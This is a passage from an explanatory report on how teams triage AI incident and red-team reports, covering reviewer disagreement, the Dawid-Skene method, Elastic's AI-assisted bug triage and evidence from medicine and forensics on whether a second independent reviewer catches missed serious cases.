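Ruth could make that argument about gas. But if nobody does the check, a provisional "critical" becomes permanent and the safety record exaggerates the harm. Reviewers also stop taking escalations seriously if there are too many.

Finally, a team can keep every reviewer's label. Storing them costs little, but anyone who analyses the data has to decide how to combine them, and may choose the method that gives the most convenient answer. An engineer also can't tell from conflicting labels whether to visit the flat. Keeping every label works best alongside one of the other procedures, so that the team has both a decision to act on and a record of who disagreed.

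### The Dawid-Skene method

A majority vote gives a careless reviewer as much weight as a careful one. Weighting reviewers by accuracy would be better, and Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate reviewers' accuracy and the right answers together when neither is known. In their example, anaesthetists used a standard form to rate 45 patients' health before surgery on a four-point scale. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) reanalyse these ratings in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*.

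For a decision to flag or not, the method works like this:

1. Make a rough guess at how likely each report is to be serious, such as the share of reviewers who flagged it.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and calculate how common serious reports are and how often each reviewer flags serious and non-serious ones.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each report is serious.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

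Suppose Ruth, Imran and an AI model have all labelled the same reports. After a few rounds, the method estimates that 5% of reports are serious. Ruth flags 90% of the serious ones and 5% of the others. Imran flags 60% and 1%, and the model flags 80% and 20%. If Ruth and the model flag a report and Imran doesn't, step 3 compares two products:

serious: 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.0144

not serious: 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.0094

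The probability that the report is serious is 0.0144 / (0.0144 + 0.0094), or about 60%. In the next round, the report counts as 0.6 of a serious report and 0.4 of a non-serious one. The table gives the results for other combinations.

| Who flagged the report | Majority vote | Estimated probability that it is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Imran | Serious | 93% |
| Ruth and the model | Serious | 60% |
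| Imran and the model | Serious | 57% |
| Ruth only | Not serious | 9% |
| Imran only | Not serious | 8% |
| The model only | Not serious | 1% |

A majority vote treats the first three rows alike. The estimates give a team a reason to check the second and third rows before the first. They also suggest that Imran seldom raises a false alarm but misses many serious reports, which would help when training him.

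Two reviewers are not enough for this, because many different explanations fit the four counts that summarise their labels. A and B's results would be expected if there were 125 serious reports and each reviewer caught 40% of them with no false alarms. The same results would be expected if there were about 19 serious reports and each reviewer caught all of them but raised around 31 false alarms. Three reviewers provide just enough information to choose between the explanations, if their mistakes are independent. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to only two AI classifiers, but started it from 400 human labels and assumed that the classifiers were fairly accurate. That can give a sensible answer, though it depends heavily on the human labels and the assumption.

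Dawid-Skene also works less well on small samples. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, combined five AI judges' scores for news summaries and compared the results with human experts' rankings. With 1,600 summaries, Dawid-Skene had a correlation of 0.555 with the experts, against 0.521 for a plain average. With 50 summaries, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.529 and 0.526. On a five-point scale, the method must estimate a 25-cell error table for each judge, and 50 summaries leave most cells nearly empty. Ahn's own method, which uses five numbers per judge, reached 0.550 on the small samples. The shortage of data is worse in triage, because a reviewer's rate of missing serious reports can be estimated only from serious reports, and there are few of them.

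The original calculation can also estimate a reviewer's chance of making a certain mistake as zero because the sample contained no examples of it. Pullin and colleagues avoid this by adding the rough equivalent of eight imaginary cases in every category to each reviewer's record, with 60% of them labelled correctly.

The assumption of independence is harder to fix. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) treats each combination of AI model and prompt as a separate reviewer, but one model with three prompts may make the same mistake three times. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that when a panel is unanimously wrong, measuring disagreement doesn't reveal the error. Dawid-Skene would treat the shared mistake as the truth and rate anyone who dissented as less accurate.

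### Noise or information

Under the Dawid-Skene model, every report is assumed to have a true label, and a reviewer who gives a different one has made an error. Many researchers object to this assumption for subjective harms. Weidinger and colleagues, who review the debate, warn that a majority vote can discard the judgment of people with direct experience of discrimination. But a red-teaming exercise has to end in a clear recommendation, and developers can't use a spread of opinions to fix a chatbot.

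There is good evidence that some disagreement is noise. In a study by Wunder and colleagues, most of the people who scored the same software flaws twice changed a severity rating. Someone who changes their own rating is probably not expressing a settled view about harm. Some of STAR's annotators also disagreed because they interpreted the instructions differently, for example on whether a fictional story containing a stereotype "promotes" it.

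STAR also provides evidence for the other side. When red-teamers tried to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, the researchers normally gave the conversation to annotators who belonged to that group. Medical professionals read the medical conversations, and fact-checkers read those about public affairs. For comparison, they also had people outside the targeted group annotate some of the hate speech and stereotype conversations.

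In the paper's most reliable comparison, members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The combined figures are less reliable because the paper reports them inconsistently. Its main table gives 45% for group members and 39% for outsiders, but its text gives 30% for outsiders. Neither outsider figure can be right if it is an average of the two rules, since outsiders' rate was 41% for both.

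In their explanations, annotators who belonged to the group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive statement, and they gave the chatbot more credit for disclaimers. The two sets of annotators seem to have different ideas of what harm is, and averaging their judgments would hide that.

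Flagging more doesn't prove that group members were more accurate, because there was no independent answer to compare theirs with. Weidinger and colleagues also argue on moral grounds that the people a slur targets have a better claim than others to decide whether it is offensive. That is persuasive for hate speech but has little bearing on whether a payment went through. Matching also didn't produce consensus, as Krippendorff's alpha across all the annotators was 0.50.

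The team can test a disagreement by checking whether it repeats. If Ruth gives the same answer when she sees the report again months later, and people with similar experience tend to agree with her, the team should treat her dissent as information. If her answer changes, her dissent is more likely to be noise. The company still has to decide about the gas report now, so it needs one action label as well as the individual ones.

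### CSET's individual annotators

The AI Incident Database keeps individual annotators' work separate from its final labels. For CSET's harm classification, two annotators independently label every incident, colleagues review their work, and a random selection gets a further check before publication. The database publishes the combined results in *CSETv1 Charts* and asks readers to report errors because "mistakes do happen". Paeth and colleagues report that the scheme covered 214 incidents by 2024.

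Besides the final classification, the AI Incident Database publishes sets for individual annotators, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. Annotators assess harm by answering smaller questions, such as whether a tangible harm occurred, whether an AI system was involved, whether its behaviour can be directly linked to the harm, and whether there is an identifiable victim. They can answer "maybe" to many of these and explain why in a notes field.

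This is more useful than a single harm label from each person. If two annotators reach different conclusions about the gas leak, their answers could show that they agreed about the danger and disagreed only about whether the agent caused it. The editors would then know which definition to look at.

### Pilot, compare, rewrite, test

In CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, the advice for anyone adapting its scheme is to apply the definitions to representative incidents, assess the results, refine the definitions and repeat. For the gas leak, a company could go through the same steps:

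1. **Pilot.** Ruth and Imran separately label 50 reports under the current rules and record their reasons.
2. **Compare.** They find that most of their severity disagreements involve near misses, because Ruth rates what could have happened and Imran rates what did.
3. **Rewrite.** The company replaces the single severity rating with two, one for actual harm and one for the worst harm that was reasonably likely. It adds the gas leak to the rules as an example.
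4. **Test.** Ruth, Imran and a colleague who took no part in the rewriting label 50 new reports.

The new reports matter because Ruth and Imran have now discussed every case in the first batch and would agree on those whatever the rules were. The two of them may also share an understanding that they never wrote down, which is why the colleague matters too.

Atherton and McGregor describe the AI Incident Database's rules as defaults, which editors may depart from when following them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence. Editors record important departures in a note. If they can't tell whether a report belongs to an existing incident, they keep it and ask for an editorial review instead of guessing. When many notes describe similar departures, the rule probably needs changing.

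### Elastic's bug reports

*Agents vs. agents*, published by the software company Elastic, gives an unusually detailed account of this process. Elastic's bug bounty programme on HackerOne received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. These reports, too, concern ordinary software. Elastic built a system in which Claude reads each report, decides whether the flaw is real and exploitable, scores its severity and recommends what to do.

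Elastic developed the rules by running the system on 300 old reports and comparing its recommendations with human analysts' decisions. It examined all the mismatches and added rules to deal with them. After five rounds, accuracy had risen from 75% to 84%. Precision, the share of the system's accept recommendations that matched the analysts' decisions, had risen from 52% to 68%.

Many of the new rules recorded things that Elastic's engineers already knew. For example, some of its products send requests to other servers by design, which looks like a vulnerability to anyone unaware of it. Such rules are probably real improvements. But Elastic, like MIT, measured its progress on the same cases it had used to write the rules, which may exaggerate the gain.

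When Elastic ran the system on its full history of 3,317 reports, it found problems that had not shown up in the sample. The system accepted too many reports of injection flaws, in which an attacker slips commands into a program's input. It rejected too many reports of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, because its rules were too strict. A type of flaw that makes up 2% of reports would appear about six times in a proportional sample of 300 and 66 times in the full set, so a failure confined to that type is easy to overlook in the sample. Elastic also found that adding rules could make the model give less weight to the existing ones. It reorganised the rules, added examples from past reports and adjusted the thresholds for particular types of flaw.

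Elastic reports 85% agreement with human decisions on 764 reports whose outcomes it already knew. It doesn't say whether it used those reports in the calibration, and it hasn't yet published results for new ones.

"Accuracy" in all these figures means matching an Elastic analyst's past decision. If the analysts wrongly dismissed a certain kind of flaw, a system is marked right for dismissing it too and wrong for catching it. Elastic considers accepting a report's framing of the problem to be the biggest source of bad triage, by people as well as AI, so the past decisions it used as an answer key presumably contain some of those mistakes.

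The most helpful change was giving the system the historical acceptance rate for each type of flaw, so that it requires more evidence for types that analysts seldom accepted. This saves work if the analysts were right, but if they were too strict, the system will be too, even as its accuracy score rises.

Elastic doesn't publish the share of valid reports that the system rejects, the most important figure for misses. Elastic does say that the system rejects about 70% of reports at the analysis stage. If it recommended accepting the other 30% of the 300-report sample, 84% accuracy and 68% precision would mean it rejected roughly 19 of the 80 reports that analysts had accepted, or nearly a quarter.

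A second Claude-based reviewer checks the first review. It scores the report's severity before seeing the first score, then checks whether the first review misapplied rules or copied language from the person who sent the report. It can agree, adjust the details or disagree. If it disagrees, a security engineer receives the report with both arguments. In tests, the second reviewer caught problems in roughly 15% of cases.

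Most of the problems Elastic lists are overestimates, such as inflated severity scores and intended features mistaken for flaws. The review also checks more closely when the recommendation is to accept a type of flaw that Elastic seldom accepts, but Elastic mentions no matching check on rejections. That makes sense for a company that receives many weak reports. For AI incidents, where a miss may do much more harm than a false alarm, the second review should check the reports the first one dismissed at least as closely as those it accepted. At Elastic, a person makes the final decision on every report, which protects against misses if that person reads the rejected ones carefully.

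### Higher agreement from narrower rules

Removing difficult questions from the criteria is the easiest way to raise agreement, but it can also make reviewers miss serious reports. Suppose 50 reports are serious, 30 because someone was hurt and 20 because someone nearly was. Ruth flags all 50 and Imran flags only the 30, so their positive agreement is 75%. If the company then rules that near misses don't count, they both flag the same 30 and agreement rises to 100%. But each can now catch at most 60% of the reports the company originally considered serious, and the gas leak is among those they miss.

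CSET faced a milder version of this choice. Its annotators agreed most readily about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and it was debatable whether annoyed fans or an embarrassed referee had suffered harm. For its own classification, CSET chose to record harmful content, discrimination and violations of rights as intangible harms, partly because annotators could judge them with reasonable certainty. It left out privacy violations and psychological harm, though it recognised both as relevant to AI. It also stopped separating intangible harms that had happened from those that might happen.

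These decisions were defensible, and CSET explained them, but they still affect the results. The database's charts count 16 incidents in law enforcement and 15 in education among all those classified. Under CSET's definition of AI harm, 14 of the law enforcement incidents remain but only six of the education ones. Some of the excluded incidents may have harmed nobody or had little to do with AI, but the definition still determines whether a chart shows the two sectors as nearly equal or shows law enforcement with more than twice as many incidents.

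Laws can have the same problem. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced AI models, has thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Reviewers should find these easy to apply once they have the facts. But Gomez and colleagues point out that a cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. They also discuss the sexualised deepfakes people made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. One image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while millions together would rate 4 or 5. Reviewers who had to rate one image at a time could agree perfectly and still miss the scale of the harm.

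A team can check for this before it adopts a new rule. It should apply the rule to reports it escalated under the old one, and ask someone who didn't write the rule to read every report that would now be dismissed.

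## Whether a second independent reviewer catches misses

A team can have a second reviewer read dismissed reports to find serious ones the first reviewer missed. How many this catches depends on how often the second reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first, and on what the team does when the two disagree.

### Either flag or both

Suppose 10,000 reports arrive, of which 100 are serious. Each reviewer has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, never sees anyone else's label, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

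| Rule | Serious reports caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 70 | 30 | 495 |
| Escalate if either of two reviewers flags | 91 | 9 | 965 |
| Escalate only if both flag | 49 | 51 | 25 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 78 | 22 | 72 |

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of serious reports, independently of one another. Under the either-flags rule, the team misses a serious report only when both reviewers miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the time. Under the both-flag rule, the team catches a serious report only when both reviewers flag it, which happens 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the time. Out of 100 serious reports, the team would miss 9 under the first rule and 51 under the second, compared with 30 for one reviewer working alone. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* calls the first rule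 "in parallel" and the second "in series".

The either-flags rule adds many false alarms for each extra catch. The first reviewer raises about seven false alarms for every serious report caught, while the second adds 21 catches and 470 false alarms, or about 22 per catch. A third reviewer who reads only the disagreements would read 983 reports. If that person is as good as the other two, the team misses fewer serious reports and raises fewer false alarms than a single reviewer, but does slightly more than twice the reading.

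All these figures assume independent mistakes. Without that assumption, the sensitivity of the either-flags rule is

s + (1 − s) × r

where s is the first reviewer's sensitivity and r is the recovery rate, the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second one flags. Independent mistakes would make r 70% in this example. If r were 30%, the team would catch 79 serious reports instead of 91, and if the second reviewer missed exactly what the first did, it would still catch only 70. Researchers in several other fields have published the figures needed to work out r.

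### Two readers of research abstracts

A systematic review tries to collect every study on a question. The search returns hundreds or thousands of abstracts, most of them irrelevant, and reviewers seldom reconsider a study once a reader has rejected it at this stage. This makes abstract screening a fair proxy for triage.

Gartlehner and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, ran a randomized trial with 280 people on an online platform. After some training, each person received 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic. About 12 people read each of the 2,000 abstracts, so the researchers could calculate how well one reader and two readers did. One reader caught 86.6% of the relevant studies and two caught 97.5%, which means the second reader caught about 81% of the relevant studies the first missed. If their mistakes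 had been fully independent, the second reader would have caught 86.6% of those studies, so the readers' misses overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance.

Specificity fell from 79.2% to 68.7%, as expected when an abstract is kept if either reader wants it. The answer key was the list of studies in two published reviews, so a reader who spotted a relevant study that the original reviewers had overlooked would have been marked wrong.

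In other comparisons, single screening missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range from none to 58%, according to an earlier review cited in *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*. The paper also describes two tests of whether such misses affected conclusions. They changed no conclusions in the first test, but in the second, single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases.

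*Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites an estimate that screening with one reader is about 60% quicker than screening with two. The saving is more than half, presumably because two readers also have to settle their disagreements.

### A model as the second reader

An AI model is a much cheaper second reader than a person. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared the two on 1,131 abstracts about the social meaning of gaze. The review's lead author screened all of them, and four trained student assistants divided the same abstracts without seeing the lead's decisions. Several AI models then screened the abstracts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so twice with the same instructions.

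The researchers eventually confirmed 316 relevant studies. The lead, the assistants and GPT-5.4 each caught between 82% and 83% of them, but they were not interchangeable as second readers. The table shows recovery rates calculated from the paper's counts.

| First reader | Misses | Second reader | Misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 54 | Assistants | 48 (89%) |
| Lead | 54 | GPT-5.4 | 45 (83%) |
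| Assistants | 56 | GPT-5.4 | 36 (64%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 55 | GPT-5.4, second run | 15 (27%) |

Together the lead and the assistants caught 98.1% of the relevant studies. The lead and GPT-5.4 caught 97.2%, and both pairs kept about 57% of all the abstracts for a full reading. The lead and Google's Gemini 3.1 also caught 98.1%, but they kept 115 more abstracts than the two human readers did.

A second run of GPT-5.4 was a poor check on the first. The two runs agreed on 91.7% of the abstracts, while the lead and the assistants agreed on 72.8%. A team that chose reviewers for their high agreement would have picked the two GPT-5.4 runs, the pair in which a second reading could add the least.

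The 89% and 83% are probably too high. The researchers read a study in full only if the lead, the assistants or one of two AI runs had kept it, so a relevant study that all four missed was not counted. A later AI run kept 13 abstracts that all four had dropped, and on a second look two of them deserved a full reading. The lead also made every final decision about relevance, which may have favoured studies that the lead had already picked. Of the seven relevant studies that only one reader or run had kept, the lead had kept six.

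### Fingerprint examiners and wrong exclusions

Forensic researchers can avoid an incomplete answer key by collecting the fingerprints themselves, so that they know whose they are. An examiner compares a print from a crime scene with one from a known person and decides that they match, that they don't (an "exclusion"), or that the evidence is inconclusive. A wrong exclusion is equivalent to dismissing a serious report.

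In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints that experts had chosen to be difficult. The examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of true matches. If their mistakes had been independent, two examiners would both have excluded the same true match about 0.56% of the time. Examiners made more mistakes on some pairs than others, so the researchers estimated 0.85% instead. A second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would have disagreed with nearly nine in ten wrong exclusions.

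The opposite error, a false match, was much rarer. There were six in 4,083 comparisons, and no two examiners made the same one.

Forensic guidelines require a second examiner to verify matches but make verifying exclusions optional. Matches get priority because a false match can help convict an innocent person, even though errors are rarest there. AI triage teams can easily develop the same imbalance, because only escalated reports are sure to get another reader.

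Few examiners would have noticed a problem from their own experience. In the study, 85% made at least one wrong exclusion, but 65% said they weren't aware of having made one since their training.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 of the examiners some of the same prints again after seven months, without telling them the prints were repeats. The examiners repeated only 30% of their wrong exclusions, and a different examiner would have repeated an estimated 19%. If every exclusion were checked a second time, the rate of wrong exclusions that survived would fall from 8.8% to 2.7% with the same examiner and to 1.7% with a new one. A person who has had time to forget a case is therefore a better second reviewer than one might expect, so a small team with nobody to spare could have the original reviewer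 check it again.

Most of those changed answers were still not correct, though. Of 226 wrong exclusions, the same examiners repeated 68 and changed 47 to a match. They called the other 111 inconclusive or judged the print too poor to use. Such answers help only if somebody acts on them, so a triage team whose second reviewer can answer "can't tell" should treat that answer as a reason to keep the report open.

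### Checks by someone who knows the first answer

Double-checking of medicines in hospitals shows what happens when the second reviewer isn't independent. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient gets them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The observers recorded how each check was done, and a reviewer who didn't know whether a dose had been checked looked for errors afterwards.

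The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed a double-check on 93.5% of them, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. Nearly all the rest were "primed" checks, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose before the second nurse had worked it out. Doses that had the required double-check were not significantly less likely to contain an error than doses that didn't (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 350 hours in total for these doses.

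The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work. It found fewer errors when nurses asked for a check that the rules didn't require (odds ratio 0.71). This may be because nurses who ask for a check want an answer, while a required check can be signed off without much care. Nurses who ask for extra checks may also be more careful to begin with.

In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double-check, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the incorrect step and did not recognise the mistake.

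Firearms examiners are also influenced by a colleague's answer. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a European study of real casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. If informed examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, blind examiners would disagree in about 9%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher status. Some of the extra disagreements may have been the blind examiners' own mistakes, but a check that rarely produces disagreement can't correct much. An informed check also leaves a misleading record, because two people appear to have reached the same conclusion separately.

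A label changes what the next reviewer looks for. If Ruth opens the gas report and sees "duplicate, closed", she will probably look for the earlier complaint, and finding the one about the burst pipe gives her enough reason to agree. Without the label, she would have started with the smell of gas. Disagreeing also takes more effort, since she would have to write down her reasons and perhaps argue with Imran. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists other obstacles, such as interruptions, heavy workloads and the belief that a check isn't needed, and triage teams presumably face those too.

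In the 10,000-report example, suppose the second reviewer accepts a "not serious" label without real scrutiny two times in three. The second review then catches 7 of the 30 misses instead of 21. The reviewers also agree more often, which makes the weaker check look more reliable.

Hiding the first reviewer's work has a drawback too, because that work may contain evidence the second reviewer would take an hour to find. The usual compromise is for the second reviewer to record a label before opening the first review, and then change it if needed. Elastic's second Claude-based reviewer works roughly like this when it scores severity. The team should save both of the second reviewer's labels so it can tell how much reading the first review changed them.

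### Breast screening with AI

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every scan, but they still miss cancers. With double reading, German screening detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some of the rest may have grown after the scan, in which case no reader could have found them.

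The largest test of an alternative to standard double reading is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group also needed 44.2% less reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

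This complicates the case for blind review, because radiologists who could see what the software had marked did better than two radiologists working without it. Unlike the medication checks, the software showed readers where to look, whereas a label such as "closed" gives the next reader a reason to stop looking. The trial also changed both how second readings were allocated and what help readers got, so it can't show how much each contributed.

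The gain in sensitivity may also overstate how much harm is prevented. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a difference that chance could explain. On those figures, most of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next round, though finding them early may still help the women concerned. In triage, a second reviewer could likewise catch more without preventing much more harm, if the additional reports mainly look serious but would have come to nothing.

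Other researchers have used AI as a separate reader. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (4% more, confidence interval 0% to 9%). In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers replaced one of the two original readers of old scans with AI. Ordinary human readings fell by 46.4%, but the AI and the remaining reader disagreed more often, and readings by arbitrators rose by 60.3%. The paper estimates an overall saving of 32.1% in reading time, and its totals imply that one arbitration counts as five ordinary readings.

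Real services may save less than this, because simulations based on old scans may underestimate how much arbitration an AI reader creates (*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*).

### Correct flags that later reviewers overrule

A team can still miss a serious case that its second reviewer caught if an arbitrator overrules that reviewer. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from a sample of 50,000 British women whose later health was known. With AI as the second reader, the results after arbitration were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5%. The arbitrators correctly overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who were later diagnosed with cancer, either between screening rounds or at the next one. The researchers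 think better explanations from the AI might help. This seems plausible, because an arbitrator has little to go on when the AI flags a case without giving a reason.

Consensus between people can be just as unpredictable. Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues (2009), in *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve*, examined a Dutch study in which two doctors independently checked each hospital record for harm caused by care, then settled differences by consensus. Kappa within the pairs was 0.64 across 4,272 records. For 119 records, a second pair repeated the process, and kappa between the two pairs was only 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.45).

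Zegers and colleagues conclude that two doctors with a consensus procedure are no more reliable than one. The study measured agreement and had no answer key, so the second doctor may still have found harm that the first missed. Either doctor may also have noticed real harm and then given way in the discussion. But the final label depended on which pair read the record. A triage team that used the same procedure would have little assurance that another pair of reviewers would reach the same decisions.

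Adding more rounds of review can cause real flaws to be rejected. *HoF-Bench* (2026) has AI models look for known security flaws in software, and other AI models triage what they find. Each finding goes through up to three rounds of review, each reviewer sees the earlier reviews, and an arbiter makes the final decision. The researchers rechecked 645 findings that the full procedure had rejected but that would have survived one or two rounds. Seventy closely matched known flaws, and another 28 matched partly.

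The longer procedure also removed 547 findings that matched no known flaw. That tradeoff may suit a software team short of time, but it would be a poor one where a miss is dangerous. Every reviewer after the first had read the earlier reviews, so the experiment doesn't show what three independent reviewers would have done.

### The missing experiment for AI triage

No published study of AI incident or red-team triage seems to have randomly assigned reports to one reviewer, two blind reviewers or two informed ones and then counted the serious cases each arrangement missed. Researchers have, however, measured how often reviewers agree.

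A trial of phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, comes fairly close to testing whether a second independent reviewer catches misses. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), 167 security analysts each sorted a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had already established that 11 of the 93 emails in the full collection were malicious. One group of analysts got the emails in random order. A second group got them in an order based on an AI agent's verdicts and could see each verdict, a short reason for it and information about the agent's accuracy. A third group got the same order as the second but didn't know that an AI was involved.

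The third group is useful because AI triage often reorders the queue as well as showing a verdict, and either could affect what a person catches. Comparing the third group with the second isolates the effect of seeing the verdict, and comparing it with the first isolates the effect of the order. AI developers could copy the design using old incident reports whose outcomes are now known. They would need a much larger number of serious cases, since a typical queue of 25 emails would contain only about three malicious ones.

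Until someone runs such a trial, figures from other fields are only a rough guide. Those from abstract screening and fingerprint comparison suggest that a second human reviewer who can't see the first reviewer's decision would catch 80% or more of the first reviewer's misses. AI incident reports are probably harder, because severity is often a matter of judgment rather than a fact like which finger left a print.

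### Where to spend a limited number of second reviews

Few teams can read every report twice. In the 10,000-report example, the first reviewer escalates 565 reports and dismisses 9,435, including 30 serious ones. The table shows what an equally good, independent second reviewer would add under different plans. In the fifth row, an AI model scores all the dismissed reports for risk, and 18 of the 30 misses are assumed to be among the 1,000 highest-scoring reports.

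| What the second reviewer reads | Extra readings | Serious reports caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 70 | 495 |
| Everything; either flag escalates | 10,000 | 91 | 965 |
| Dismissed reports only | 9,435 | 91 | 965 |
| Escalated reports only; both must flag | 565 | 49 | 25 |
| The 1,000 riskiest dismissals | 1,000 | 83 | 544 |
| 1,000 random dismissals | 1,000 | 72 | 545 |

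Under the either-flags rule, a second reviewer who reads every report catches no more misses than one who reads only the reports the first reviewer dismissed, because reports the first reviewer escalated go forward regardless. A team needs a second label on escalated reports only if it wants to reduce false alarms or measure agreement.

Rereading only the escalated reports takes little work and is common, but it can't recover any misses. If the second reviewer can close reports, it adds 21 new misses. Many organisations already do this without calling it a second review, when a senior colleague reads whatever the first reviewer escalates.

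Rereading the dismissed reports catches about one extra serious report per 450 readings. Annotators in Google DeepMind's STAR exercise spent 12 minutes on a conversation. At that rate, 450 readings take 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks, plus the time to deal with 22 false alarms. That seems worthwhile to catch a report about a gas leak but not one about a chatbot that gets film dates wrong, so whether to reread the dismissals depends on how serious the team's worst misses are.

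An AI model can reread every dismissal for very little money, so the main expense is having people deal with the false alarms. GPT-5.4 recovered few of its own misses, so a person or a different model is a better choice for the second review than the model that made the first decision.

Selecting the riskiest dismissals for a second review is the most efficient plan in the table, at about 16 hours per additional serious report found, and it resembles what the Swedish radiologists did. But the figure of 18 out of 30 is invented. If the risk score is no better than chance, the plan recovers two misses, the same as a random sample. If the model gives low scores to the same kinds of report that the first reviewer misses, the plan could recover fewer than two.

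The reason for a dismissal also helps show where a second reader would be useful. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* reports that research teams kept between 98% and 100% of relevant studies when they skipped the second reader for abstracts that had failed on several criteria, or on an objective one. In AI triage, a report that names no AI system and describes no event probably needs only one reader. A report closed because the harm "wasn't severe enough" deserves two, since reviewers disagree most about severity.

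A random sample catches very few misses, but it is the only one of the less labor-intensive plans that tests the dismissals nobody thought were risky. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of software testing research, shows how a team can combine the approaches. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted 2,245 papers for the review. Two of the researchers, who couldn't see the model's labels or each other's, then read everything it had kept and a sample of what it had rejected, 385 papers in all. The model had wrongly rejected only one of the roughly 110 papers that both researchers agreed to keep, but because they read only a sample of the rejected papers, it may have wrongly rejected several more.

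Samples have to be fairly large to be useful for this. In the 10,000-report example, a random sample of 200 dismissals would contain no serious reports about half the time, while a sample of 1,000 would nearly always contain at least one.

A second reviewer who receives only dismissed reports knows what the first reviewer decided. Ulery and colleagues raised this problem with fingerprints, where an examiner who receives only matches to verify knows the first examiner's conclusion. They recommend including a mixture of conclusions. A team that rereads 1,000 dismissals could mix in 150 escalated reports at random and remove every label. At 12 minutes each, the added reports would take another 30 hours.

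## Why reviewers miss the same cases

Two reviewers who never see each other's work can still miss the same reports, because some reports are harder than others. If each reviewer misses 20% of serious reports and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss the same 4%. The real figure is nearly always higher, and a formula from software engineering gives the difference.

### The formula for joint misses

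In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee worked out how often the versions would fail together if some inputs were harder to handle than others. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied the same reasoning to people looking for faults in a program, which is much closer to triage.

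Let m be the share of a pool of reviewers who would miss a particular serious report. If a team picks two of them at random and keeps them apart, the chance that both miss that report is m × m. Across all serious reports, the chance that both miss is the average of m². The variance of m, which measures how much difficulty differs between reports, is the average of m² minus the square of the average of m. Rearranging gives:

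chance that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of m

Two reviewers from the same pool can't be expected to do better than independence predicts, because the variance in difficulty across reports can't be negative. They can be expected to match that prediction only if every report is equally hard.

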